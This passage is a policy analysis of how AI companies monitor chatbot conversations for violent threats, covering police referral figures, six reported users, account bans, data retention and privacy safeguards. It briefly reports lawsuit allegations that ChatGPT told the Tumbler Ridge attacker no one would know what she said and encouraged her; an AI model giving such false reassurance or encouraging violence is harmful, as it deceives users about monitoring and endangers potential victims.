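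The list of cases is also unrepresentative, because each became known through a death or an attack. Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 users in a year whose messages are as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, and three of them later attack someone. Those three will be in the news, and their logs may end up in court, but nobody will write about the other 997. It will seem to newspaper readers that users like these go on to attack people, although 99.7% of them did not.

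These numbers are invented, but what the company should have done depends on the share of attackers. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, calling the police was worthwhile if the risk was above about 1%. Three attackers in 1,000 is a risk of only 0.3%, while thirty is 3%, which would justify reporting all 1,000. We can't tell from Tumbler Ridge alone which figure is closer to the truth.

The list also omits successful interventions, because they rarely become public. If a user calms down after a chatbot urges him to see a doctor, there is no attack to report, and police rarely publicise a visit that ended with a family locking up its guns. Other attackers may have used a chatbot without anyone finding out, perhaps because they deleted their chats or ran a downloadable model at home. Most of the known cases involve ChatGPT, but it also has more users than most of its rivals, so the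 number of cases is weak evidence of whether it is more dangerous.

Some threats surface only when somebody else reports the person. A threat assessment leader told Mother Jones about half a dozen or so recent cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible violence at work. The chatbot use came to light after an investigation had begun. Another source, who works in the AI industry, called business accounts "a total blind spot", because AI companies sell them with a promise that they will rarely look at users' conversations. OpenAI had more than nine million business users by April 2026. It reserves the right to monitor their accounts for safety, but the source doubted that anyone would see an employee's violent messages.

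OpenAI could estimate the missing share better than anyone else. It knows which accounts it banned for violence in 2025 and has a name or email address for many of them. Under strict privacy rules, an independent researcher could check a sample against court records a year or two later and count how many of the users had been charged with a violent crime. The count would miss users who were never caught or couldn't be identified, but it would show roughly how often a user who alarms OpenAI's reviewers goes on to hurt someone.

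## Bans and police referrals: published figures and known cases

OpenAI and Anthropic publish several totals for banned accounts and contacts with police, but these don't show how many of the users were planning violence. Court documents, police records and news reports have revealed a handful of individual referrals, which give a better idea of what happens after a company contacts the police.

### Referrals and police requests

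OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, as Constantin reported. That is about one for every six million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI announced the number together with its plan for a report on violence prevention, so the referrals presumably concern violence. It gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals prevented murders and how many involved people who were joking. They also can't tell whether referrals rose after OpenAI loosened its criteria, because they have no earlier figure for comparison. The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could answer both questions.

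In a referral, the company contacts the police. Police can also request data from the company, usually with a subpoena or a search warrant. In an emergency, they can ask for data without a court order, and OpenAI may disclose it if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of requests the company received in the first half of 2026. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI also reported how many requests led it to disclose data.

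| Type of request | What police ask for | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | Name, email address, payment details | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | What the user wrote or uploaded, and the replies | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | Data needed to prevent death or serious injury | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The 28 emergency requests work out at 14 a quarter, so OpenAI seems to contact the police about dangerous users more than ten times as often as the police send it an emergency request. That makes sense, because police can only ask about someone they already know of, while OpenAI has conversations that nobody else has seen. The rise from 10 to 28 may reflect police asking for chat logs more often rather than more dangerous users, since requests of the other two kinds also doubled or nearly tripled.

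OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests in late 2025, compared with 62 of 75 content requests. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Some of the people may have had no account, or the police may not have shown that anyone was in danger.

OpenAI and Anthropic each report child sexual abuse far more often than OpenAI reports users to the police over violence. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Much of the difference between abuse and violence reports probably comes from the available evidence. Hash matching produced 12,614 (84%) of Anthropic's reports. A hash match is close to proof, and nothing comparable exists for a plan that someone has just typed.

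### Why ban totals say little about violence

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to the transparency page it updated in July (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier version of the page, published in January, covers July to December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
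| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of bans appealed | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold. The share of banned users who appealed barely changed, but appeals were about three times as likely to succeed. If the success rate had stayed at 3.3%, Anthropic would have restored about 13,000 accounts instead of 42,000.

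The most obvious explanation is that Anthropic banned a larger share of people by mistake as it banned more of them. It may also have become more lenient about appeals, or decided some of them in a later half-year than the one in which users filed them. Anthropic doesn't say which. The reversal rate also doesn't measure the share of all bans that were mistaken, because about 96% of banned users never appealed. Some of them had surely broken the rules, but others may have found it easier to open a new account.

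Whatever the explanation, it probably has little to do with violence. Anthropic bans users for breaking any of its rules, including its consumer and commercial terms and its list of supported countries, and a spammer with 500 accounts counts 500 times. If 10,000 of the 11.4 million bans were for violence, and those users appealed at the same rate as everyone else, they would have filed about 350 appeals. Even if every one of those bans had been a mistake, the overall reversal rate would be only about a tenth of a percentage point higher than if none had been, so readers can't judge the accuracy of Anthropic's violence detector from these figures.

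The total suggests that people read few of the conversations behind the bans. Anthropic closed about 63,000 accounts a day. At ten minutes a case, as assumed in the earlier staffing example, reading something from each account would have required about 1,800 full-time reviewers. Software presumably made most of these decisions, whereas both companies describe a human review for referrals to police.

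### The missing numbers

Outsiders would need four counts to judge how well a company finds users planning violence: accounts flagged for violence, accounts reviewed by a person, bans, and referrals. They could then see where cases drop out. If software flagged a million accounts and staff reviewed 5,000, the shortage of reviewers would matter more than the referral threshold. The threshold would matter much more if staff reviewed 100,000 accounts and referred 200. OpenAI has published only its number of referrals, and Anthropic hasn't published a total for any of the four.

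Figures for referrals by country would show whether OpenAI contacts police outside the United States as readily as at home. Its promise of direct contacts with Canadian police suggests that referrals abroad had been a weakness. Figures by type of threat would also be useful, because a threat to a named person calls for a different response from a fantasy about attacking a shopping centre.

The most valuable missing figures are how often police found a weapon, a victim who was already frightened, a person in a mental health crisis, or nothing of concern. Breaking down a total of 200 referrals into those four categories would begin to show whether OpenAI's judgement was good. Police don't always tell a company what came of its report, and if they find nothing on a visit, that doesn't prove the person was harmless. Even so, incomplete results would be much more useful than the total alone.

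Anthropic already breaks down its child-abuse reports by how it found the material. It could do the same for violence without revealing anything that would help an attacker avoid detection.

### Six users whom companies reported

The table lists six referrals from 2026 with enough detail to compare. Only the first came from OpenAI, and it dates from the spring, before the 200 or so referrals that the company made between July and September.

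| User | What the user wrote | Delay | Police action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida man, ChatGPT, from March | He would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month | Local police had the chats by May | Checked on the woman and arrested him | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Oklahoma man, Claude support chat, June | He would come to Anthropic's office with his pistol | Not public | San Francisco police took a report | He kept his account |
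| Claude user, 29 July | The user would bomb Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon | One day | San Francisco police took a report | No known arrest |
| Claude user, August | He had a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | Friday afternoon to Tuesday morning | San Francisco police took a report | Ban; no arrest by 4 September |
| Florida woman, Claude, 26–27 September | She would "shoot up" a sheriff's office and had a new gun | Four days or less | Arrested her at home | Felony charge |
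| South Korean man, Claude, 24 November | He would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Eight days until the visit | Went to his home with a special unit on standby | No explosives found |

### The plan to kill a former girlfriend

Of the six cases, only the one OpenAI reported had a detailed plan. The user, a 25-year-old financial analyst, began writing to ChatGPT in March about the end of a six-month relationship. According to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), he listed the woman's hobbies and the places she often went. He planned to wait for her in a gym car park, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also said he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he had never owned a gun.

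OpenAI noticed a Florida man's ChatGPT conversations about a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, reviewed them and reported him to the FBI. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today report, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office in May. By then he was also threatening her family. An officer who read the messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

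Deputies then went to see whether the woman was safe. She told them that he had been jealous and controlling, and that she had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid to do it in person. He had kept contacting her, sometimes from app-generated phone numbers, and she had saved screenshots of his threats and insults. This evidence, which a chatbot company couldn't have gathered itself, showed that the man's behaviour outside ChatGPT matched what he had written there.

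Deputies arrested him that month. He faced up to 25 years in prison on three felony charges, which CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* describes as making death threats, cyberstalking and unlawfully using a communications device. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to all three in return for a sentence without prison. The court withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation. According to 박, he has to wear an electronic tag for the first two years.

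The referral did some good, because it brought police to a woman who was already being harassed by the man who said he would kill her. It is less clear whether it was fast enough. If he set his deadline in March, as 박 implies, it had passed weeks before the sheriff's office read the chats. OpenAI hasn't said when it contacted the FBI, so the company, the FBI or both could have caused the delay.

### Threats against Anthropic

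Most of the known Anthropic cases come from San Francisco police records. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which retells a San Francisco Standard investigation, counts at least nine reports in 2026 about threats to the company's executives and employees. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or its customer support service. In all five, Anthropic gave the police the user's identifying information, such as a name, email address, phone number or billing address.

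The bomb threat of 29 July was the most specific of these. The user named the building, the afternoon and 20 pounds of C4, a plastic explosive, and told Claude to call the emergency number. Claude replied with that number and a suicide helpline. Anthropic reported the threat the next day, after the bomb should have gone off. Its analyst told the police he didn't find the threat credible because there had been no attack, and the offices were closed that week. He could be that confident only because the deadline had passed, and a reviewer who read the conversation at noon on 29 July would have had far more reason to worry.

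In June, by contrast, an Anthropic employee judged a vague threat credible and reported it to the police. A man in Oklahoma had spent more than $1,000 on credits to build an app, couldn't get a refund or reach a human, and wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma, but the employee ran a background check and found a criminal history involving violence. The man later said that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do" and that it had never closed his account. OpenAI had closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account but had not told the police before the attack.

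In the August case, the user said he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his sights. When a reporter reached him by phone, he said he had been joking and was embarrassed. The employee who spoke to the police wanted a record of the incident and wasn't worried about his own safety. Wanting a record is reasonable in threat assessment, because a second threat is easier to interpret if someone wrote down the first. But the company waited until after the weekend to make one, and the employee's aim doesn't explain the delay.

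### The sheriff's office

In the second Florida case, the user threatened a local sheriff's office, so Anthropic had no stake of its own. Constantin (2026), in *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*, reports that the woman wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and said the next day that she had got a new gun. By 30 September, Anthropic had reviewed and reported the messages, deputies had arrested her, and prosecutors had filed a charge. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, notes that the offence, making a written threat of violence, is a second-degree felony in Florida. The court scheduled her plea hearing for 2 November.

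According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a diary. That may be true, but someone who had meant the threat might well say the same. Constantin doesn't report whether deputies found the gun. Finding it would be better evidence of danger than the threat or her explanation, but still weak, since many people in Florida own guns and don't attack anyone.

### The police visit in South Korea

The South Korean case is an example of a mistaken referral. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports that a man in his 40s disliked Claude's answers and wrote that he would come to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and would send explosives as freight. Anthropic immediately gave his message and user information to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. They traced him through his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

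Officers arrived at his flat in Namyangju, near Seoul, on 2 December, while a special unit waited outside. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, says they wanted to check for explosives and other hazardous materials, but they found none. The man told them he had been irritated and had cursed at the AI as a joke, and the officers ended the operation on the spot. New Vision calls it a raid, while Moon (2026), in *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*, calls it a visit.

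Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) cites Korean reporting that the authorities were still considering whether he had committed a crime.

If Anthropic did report him immediately, agencies spent almost all of the eight days passing on the information and finding his address. A parcel sent on 24 November could have reached San Francisco before the police reached his flat. A faster decision at Anthropic would then have made little difference, and the same delay could affect any referral that crosses a border.

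### Whether these referrals prevented violence

None of the six users is known to have attacked anyone after the referral, but this doesn't show whether the police prevented any attacks, because the users may never have meant to carry one out. The two men who said they were joking had an obvious reason to say so, but most people who threaten a company over a bad chatbot answer are probably only venting.

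The former analyst's case is the most likely to have been a prevented attack. He had a victim, a place and a method in mind, and he was already harassing her. The lawyer said he had no guns, which makes a shooting less likely, though he could have bought one or used something else. I think the referral was plainly justified, whether or not he would have killed her.

Even a successful referral policy might have few visible successes. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of when to call the police, that one in 100 of the people OpenAI refers would otherwise attack someone, and that a police visit prevents one in ten of these attacks. At 200 referrals a quarter, OpenAI would refer 1,000 people in 15 months, including ten attackers. The police would stop one, but nobody could be sure that they had. The other nine would attack even though OpenAI had warned the police, and news outlets would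 report each attack as a failure. The police would have visited the remaining 990 people unnecessarily.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing people just above the referral threshold with people just below it. The two groups should be about equally dangerous, so if fewer of the referred users later faced charges for violence, the referrals were probably working. Because attacks are so rare, researchers would need thousands of cases, and probably data from several companies.

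The known cases are also unusually easy to detect. All six users openly threatened someone, and one demanded that Claude call the emergency services. Only the analyst had clearly started planning. These cases don't show whether the companies would notice the invented user who asks about police response times but never threatens his former colleagues. Publicity about arrests may lead such users to keep quiet, but it may also discourage people from making threats as a joke, so reviewers would see fewer false alarms.

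### When the company is the target

Four of the five Anthropic cases involve threats against Anthropic itself. The San Francisco records cover threats to Anthropic's employees, and the company's reports about other victims would mostly go to police elsewhere. The Florida sheriff's office case became public only because of an arrest. The four cases therefore don't show that Anthropic protects its own staff more eagerly than it protects other people.

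A company still has a conflict of interest when a user threatens its own offices. In deciding whether to call the police, it normally weighs the danger to strangers against the harm to the user. Here a missed attack would harm the company itself, while a mistaken report would still harm the user, so the company has good reason to report weaker threats than it would if the target were someone else. Anthropic publishes no referral threshold, so outsiders can't check whether it applies the same one to threats against itself and threats against others.

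Anthropic also decides how much to tell the police. In the August case it told them that the user "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but gave them no transcripts, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. Withholding a transcript protects the user's privacy, since much of a long conversation may be unrelated to the threat. But it leaves the police relying on a summary from the company that feels threatened. The known quotation is alarming, but it concerns one executive and a rifle, not everyone at the company. The police would have needed at least the messages around the threat, including Claude's replies, to judge whether the man was joking.

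In OpenAI's case, the sheriff's office received two months of the analyst's messages without any of ChatGPT's replies. Whoever left them out, officers couldn't see whether ChatGPT had calmed or encouraged him. OpenAI has an interest in that question, given the lawsuits over what ChatGPT told the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

Anthropic still had good reason to act on the threats. Any employer would report a bomb threat, and a company knows better than anyone whether its building is occupied. Some threats have also been made outside chats. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* recounts that, days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. OpenAI has locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat to its staff.

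Anthropic could reduce this conflict of interest without reporting fewer threats. Staff outside its security team, or an independent assessor, could decide whether a threat against the company meets the standard it uses for other victims. In an emergency, they could review the decision afterwards to avoid delay. Anthropic could also list these referrals separately in its transparency figures. If police found a real danger in one in 50 referrals about threats against Anthropic but one in five about threats against other people, that would suggest the company was calling the police too readily on its own behalf.

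## What monitoring costs in privacy

OpenAI referred about one in six million of its weekly users to the police in the third quarter of 2026, but its software checks what all of them write. Most people who lose some privacy to monitoring never planned to hurt anyone.

### Who bears each cost

Machine scanning affects every user's privacy. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent illegal activity and misuse. Anthropic also uses detection and monitoring to enforce its Usage Policy, which applies to anyone who sends text to its products. For most people, a program calculates a score that nobody looks at, so the direct harm is small. The larger worry is that people may write less freely when they know their messages are scanned.

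Human review affects fewer people than automated scanning but is more intrusive. In the earlier example of a service with 1.2 billion users, two good detectors still flagged about 12,000 harmless users a week for review. These would include crime writers, people afraid of a violent partner and people frightened by their own thoughts, so reviewers would see unusually intimate conversations. Google's staff and contractors also read some Gemini chats to judge the quality of the replies. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) asks people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

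Storing a conversation creates a risk that someone else, such as a hacker or a litigant, will get it later. It also makes deletion less certain than users assume. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by the New York Times. One user's complaint that "deleted" chats were being saved for a judge drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat. The case did not concern violence, but a court could issue a similar order about chats that a company stores for safety.

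Monitoring also produces new information about a person's state of mind, such as a classifier's score, a reviewer's notes or one of OpenAI's safety summaries. An accurate inference may be the most sensitive fact the company holds about someone, and a chatbot or reviewer can treat them unfairly if the inference is wrong. In its disclosures for US states, OpenAI says it doesn't process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". That phrase comes from state privacy law and may have a narrow meaning, but someone who read it would be unlikely to expect ChatGPT to keep notes about their suicidal thoughts.

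When a company sends a conversation to the police, it exposes private information about the user and anyone the user has written about. A man's messages about his former colleagues might also mention his brother's drug use or a friend's immigration status, and officers checking whether he has a gun would then learn about that too.

People whom a company wrongly reports are harmed most. A special police unit went to the flat of the South Korean man who threatened Anthropic, although he said he had only been cursing at Claude. Such a visit could be much worse for someone in a mental health crisis. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* mentions a man whom police killed in 2025 during a delusional episode linked to a chatbot, though the episode didn't begin with a company's referral. Al-Sibai also raises the risk of swatting, in which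 someone makes threats in another person's name to send armed police to their home. A company that gives police an account holder's name and address can't be sure the account holder wrote the threat.

Users flagged by mistake may have to give up more privacy to appeal. Since July 2026, Anthropic may ask some users for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their face, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Persona, which also checks ages for OpenAI, carries out the verification. Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said this applies only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. Although an identity check can help to recognise a banned user or a child, it can't show whether a novelist's murder scene is fiction. An innocent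 writer could therefore hand over a face scan without showing that the flag was a mistake.

### How long companies keep conversations

When a user deletes an ordinary chat, it disappears from their history immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* Both companies keep flagged chats much longer.

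| Consumer service | Ordinary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | No stated limit for banned content or accounts |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training | Up to 2 years for chats that software flags; up to 7 years for the scores |
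| Gemini | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns activity history off | Up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed, even if the user deletes them |

All three companies allow themselves to keep some data longer for legal or security reasons.

At Anthropic, the longer retention period starts when software flags a chat as breaking the rules, whether or not a person agrees, so a false alarm also means the company keeps the chat longer. If the service in the earlier example kept every chat flagged by its first detector for two years, it would at any time hold material from about 125 million mistaken flags and about 110,000 correct ones. The number of people affected would be smaller, because some would be flagged many times.

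Anthropic can also keep the score for five years after it deletes the chat. Without the chat, a person would have no evidence that the software had misread a joke. Deleting the score and the chat at the same time would fix this. But if both were deleted very quickly, nobody could read the conversation when a user appealed, and the company would lack the record it needs to recognise a banned user who returns.

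Better detectors may also need more stored data. When Anthropic introduced five-year data retention for users who allow training, it said their chats would make its detection systems "less likely to flag harmless conversations" (Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025)). This is plausible because a classifier needs examples of harmless chats that look alarming. But Anthropic also uses flagged conversations from users who refuse training to improve its models and its detection of harmful content, so a novelist who refuses may still contribute the chapters that caused a false alarm.

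### What business customers can avoid

Many businesses can get stronger privacy protection than any consumer. OpenAI logs what business software sends through its API and, by default, keeps the logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can have zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the replies after processing a request, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", but it must first warn the customer in writing. After the withdrawal, its staff can read what its classifiers flag.

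From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required conversations with its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, even for businesses that had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, nobody at the company could read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers could open them in limited circumstances, such as after a conversation was flagged, and each access was recorded in a log that reviewers couldn't alter.

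In a risk report that August, Anthropic called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). On 1 September, less than three months after the rule began, Anthropic announced a replacement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* attributes the change to customers' objections.

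Under the replacement, the customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that no review by Anthropic employees is required. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across interactions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the details.

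Both companies designed these systems mainly for other dangers. Anthropic's looks for signs of serious misuse such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, and OpenAI's announcement discusses coordinated accounts and misbehaving agents. If the systems also flagged planned violence, they could work well when an employee threatens his workplace, because the employer can talk to him and his manager. They would work less well for an app run by a business that doesn't know its users. OpenAI would know only that something severe had happened, which is too little to judge whether an attack is imminent or to give the police a useful report.

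Even if the AI company does not read a user's conversations, the user's employer may be able to. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes a May 2026 revision under which administrators of OpenAI business workspaces can view, export and delete any user's conversations. Google lets administrators of its business products keep Gemini conversations indefinitely. An employee writing about a hated supervisor may have more to fear from this workplace access than from a reviewer at the AI company.

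Google's terms vary widely between products. Google's *Abuse monitoring* says that the company keeps prompts and replies sent through the Gemini API for 55 days and lets authorised staff read flagged material. On Google Cloud, Google by default exempts customers with a master agreement from human review of one version of Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several steps a customer must take to reach zero retention, and a large bank can manage these more easily than a small clinic.

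Neither OpenAI's new system nor Anthropic's covers ordinary consumer accounts. One reason is that consumers have less bargaining power than businesses. Another is that a bank can act on a flag it receives, but if flags about a consumer went only to him, the person planning an attack would be the only one to see the warning.

### Anthropic's "good-faith belief" clause

On 8 June 2026, Anthropic published a new consumer privacy policy, effective 8 July. It allows Anthropic to share personal data with law enforcement, other authorities or third parties if it has a "good-faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary for certain purposes. The company must honestly believe this, but it can be wrong, and nobody outside the company has to agree first.

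The old and new texts, which ConductAtlas sets side by side, show that the change was smaller than it may sound. OpenAI's clause is broader in one respect.

| | Anthropic, January 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anthropic "determines" that disclosure is necessary | Good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary | For rule-breaking, OpenAI's "sole discretion" |
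| Safety | Health and safety of the user or anyone else | Serious harm to any person or to property | Safety of users, employees or the public |
| Crime | Fraud, or helping official investigations | Fraud or other illegal activity | Fraud or other illegal activity |
| Company rules | Enforcing contractual commitments | Enforcing its terms | Any violation of its terms or policies |

The January text already let Anthropic warn the police about a dangerous user without a court order. It also ended with a clause allowing any disclosure the law permits. The July text names law enforcement and adds harm to property and illegal activity in general. "Reasonably necessary" also seems slightly easier to meet than "necessary".

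The new policy caused controversy, Erard (2026) reported in *Polémica con Claude por su nueva política de privacidad*, an article for the Spanish-language site Hipertextual. In the headline, Erard asked whether Claude shares people's identity documents with the police. The policy would allow this, because the same revision added identity documents and face scans to the data Anthropic may collect and the clause on disclosure covers personal data in general, but that doesn't mean Anthropic routinely does it.

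The most serious objection is to the phrase "illegal activity". Most people would accept a report about a planned school shooting, but the same clause could cover a woman seeking an abortion where it is a crime, or a protester in a country that has banned protests. Anthropic may not intend to report either, but its policy would allow it to, and a government could press the company to do so. A separate rule limiting voluntary reports to serious physical harm would still allow every referral discussed earlier.

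In Anthropic's defence, such wording is common. ConductAtlas quotes comparable clauses from Meta and from YouTube Kids, which also uses the words "good-faith belief". Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change as "added clarity around when data may be shared with third parties". That description is partly fair, because the old catch-all was so vague. But the new clause still sets no threshold for calling the police and, unlike OpenAI's standard for referrals, it doesn't require the harm to be imminent.

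Both companies make stricter promises about data that governments request. Anthropic says it requires valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant, unless it believes an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US police the content of a conversation (OpenAI, 2026). Officers making an emergency request must explain why they don't have time to get one. Both companies also promise to notify the user, with exceptions.

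These promises limit what police can get by asking, but not what a company can volunteer. The promise to notify users doesn't cover referrals either. Warning a user before a police visit could be dangerous, but a company could tell him some months later, once any investigation had ended. Someone whom police had quietly looked into and dismissed as a threat could then complain.

### Public reaction to reporting users

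OpenAI's disclosure in August 2025 that it might report users to the police drew angry responses online. The novelist John Darnielle mocked the idea that calling the police would help. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about defence lawyers, who often write about crimes on behalf of clients and need confidentiality. Others expected government pressure to expand reporting beyond threats to other people. Al-Sibai quotes these reactions because they are vivid, so they don't show how many users shared the objections.

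Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, blamed OpenAI's critics instead. He argued that people who sued the company over what unwell users did and demanded guardrails should have expected this result. His point became stronger in 2026, when families of the Tumbler Ridge victims sued OpenAI for failing to report a user. OpenAI has angered some people by reporting users and others by not reporting them, and it can't satisfy both groups by changing its threshold for reporting.

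The NYU Center on Tech Policy proposed a narrower threshold with a human check, which would address some of the objections to reports to the police but not objections to the scanning itself.

Some users may also have had good reason to expect confidentiality. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that conversations with ChatGPT should be private, like those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT told the Tumbler Ridge attacker that she could tell it anything and no one would know. Users are much more likely to remember a line like that than a clause in a privacy policy. Training chatbots to describe monitoring truthfully when asked would be an easy improvement.

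### Whether monitoring deters people from seeking help

Users who fear being reported to the police may stop telling a chatbot about their violent thoughts, though others may stop making joking threats. Losing those disclosures would matter much more if people told nobody than if they told a doctor or a friend instead. Researchers can't easily separate these effects by asking people in a survey whether they would be less open, because people are poor at predicting what they would do in a crisis.

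A company could test whether telling users about monitoring discourages them from discussing their own violent thoughts. It would show a random half of a group of users a prominent notice that reviewers may read flagged chats and may contact the police, and show the other half the usual screen. It would then compare how many people in each half discussed such thoughts and how many followed a link to a crisis line. If one user in 1,000 normally raised such thoughts during the study, detecting a 10% fall would require about 1.6 million people in each half, at the usual statistical standards. Few academic researchers could recruit that many, but it is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The study would also need anonymous interviews to learn whether the messages people held back were jokes or requests for help.

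Even a small effect could matter. Suppose that 1,200 users are planning violence, as in the earlier example, and that fear of being reported makes 10% of them stop confiding in the chatbot. If the chatbot would have talked one in 100 of those 120 people out of an attack, their silence leads to about one more attack, as many as the 1,000 referrals in the earlier calculation prevented. If the chatbot would instead have encouraged them, as ChatGPT allegedly did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker, their silence might save lives. Whether scaring users away does harm therefore depends on how well the chatbot responds, and the harm grows as a company improves its replies.

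### Monitoring with fewer people reading

Companies already use software to sort conversations before staff read any, and a better second check would keep more harmless users' conversations from being read. But automation can also hide errors. If a company let software close accounts or send reports without human review, a novelist would avoid the embarrassment of a stranger reading his draft, but police might visit him because no one had caught the software's mistake.

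Companies can also hide the user's identity from the reviewer. Google disconnects Gemini chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. This works for judging the quality of an answer, but people often identify themselves in what they write, and a message about "my boss at the Leeds office" may reveal who wrote it even without a name. A reviewer assessing a threat of violence also needs to see the user's other conversations, and someone must be able to recover the name if the threat is real. Under an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company separated flagged text from the user's ID for training but could reconnect them to enforce its rules. A company could require a second employee to approve each reconnection.

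Deleting chats quickly protects every user's privacy, including that of people no detector ever flags, but it also removes context. If the invented man with the grievance used Gemini with his activity history turned off, his Monday morning chat could be gone by Thursday afternoon, when he asks about the cleaners. A company could delete ordinary chats quickly and keep a little more from accounts with a recent warning sign, but the first signs often look harmless.

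### Publishing statistics without exposing individuals

Some uses of monitoring data don't require looking at any particular person. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* reported on an analysis of 250,000 conversations during one week. About 0.002% broke the company's election rules, or roughly five conversations if the percentage applies to the whole sample. But with a number that small, someone who already knew about four of the five could learn something about the fifth from the published figure.

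Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this kind of leak. The company adds random noise to a result so that it would be almost as likely whether or not any one person's data were included. Formally, a method M has this property with a privacy level ε if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

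A smaller ε gives more privacy. When ε is 0.5, including a person's data can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely. If each person counts only once, the company can do this by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 to the count.

That would hardly affect OpenAI's total of more than 200 referrals in a quarter, but it would make a figure for a country with two referrals almost meaningless. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. If the same person appears in ten such figures, ε rises to 5 and the limit of 1.65 becomes about 148. OpenAI could still safely publish its main totals and combine small countries into regions.

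Differential privacy can't help find someone planning an attack, because it is designed to hide the effect of any one person's data. It is useful for telling the public how monitoring works, but the detector still has to process individual conversations.

### Sealed hardware and outside audits

Confidential computing is more directly useful for detection. It runs software in a protected part of a processor, where even the machine's operator should not be able to read the data. Through remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which program is running, which a user's device can check before sending anything. A monitor model could then read four days of messages inside the protected area and release them to a reviewer only if the score it gave them passed a threshold.

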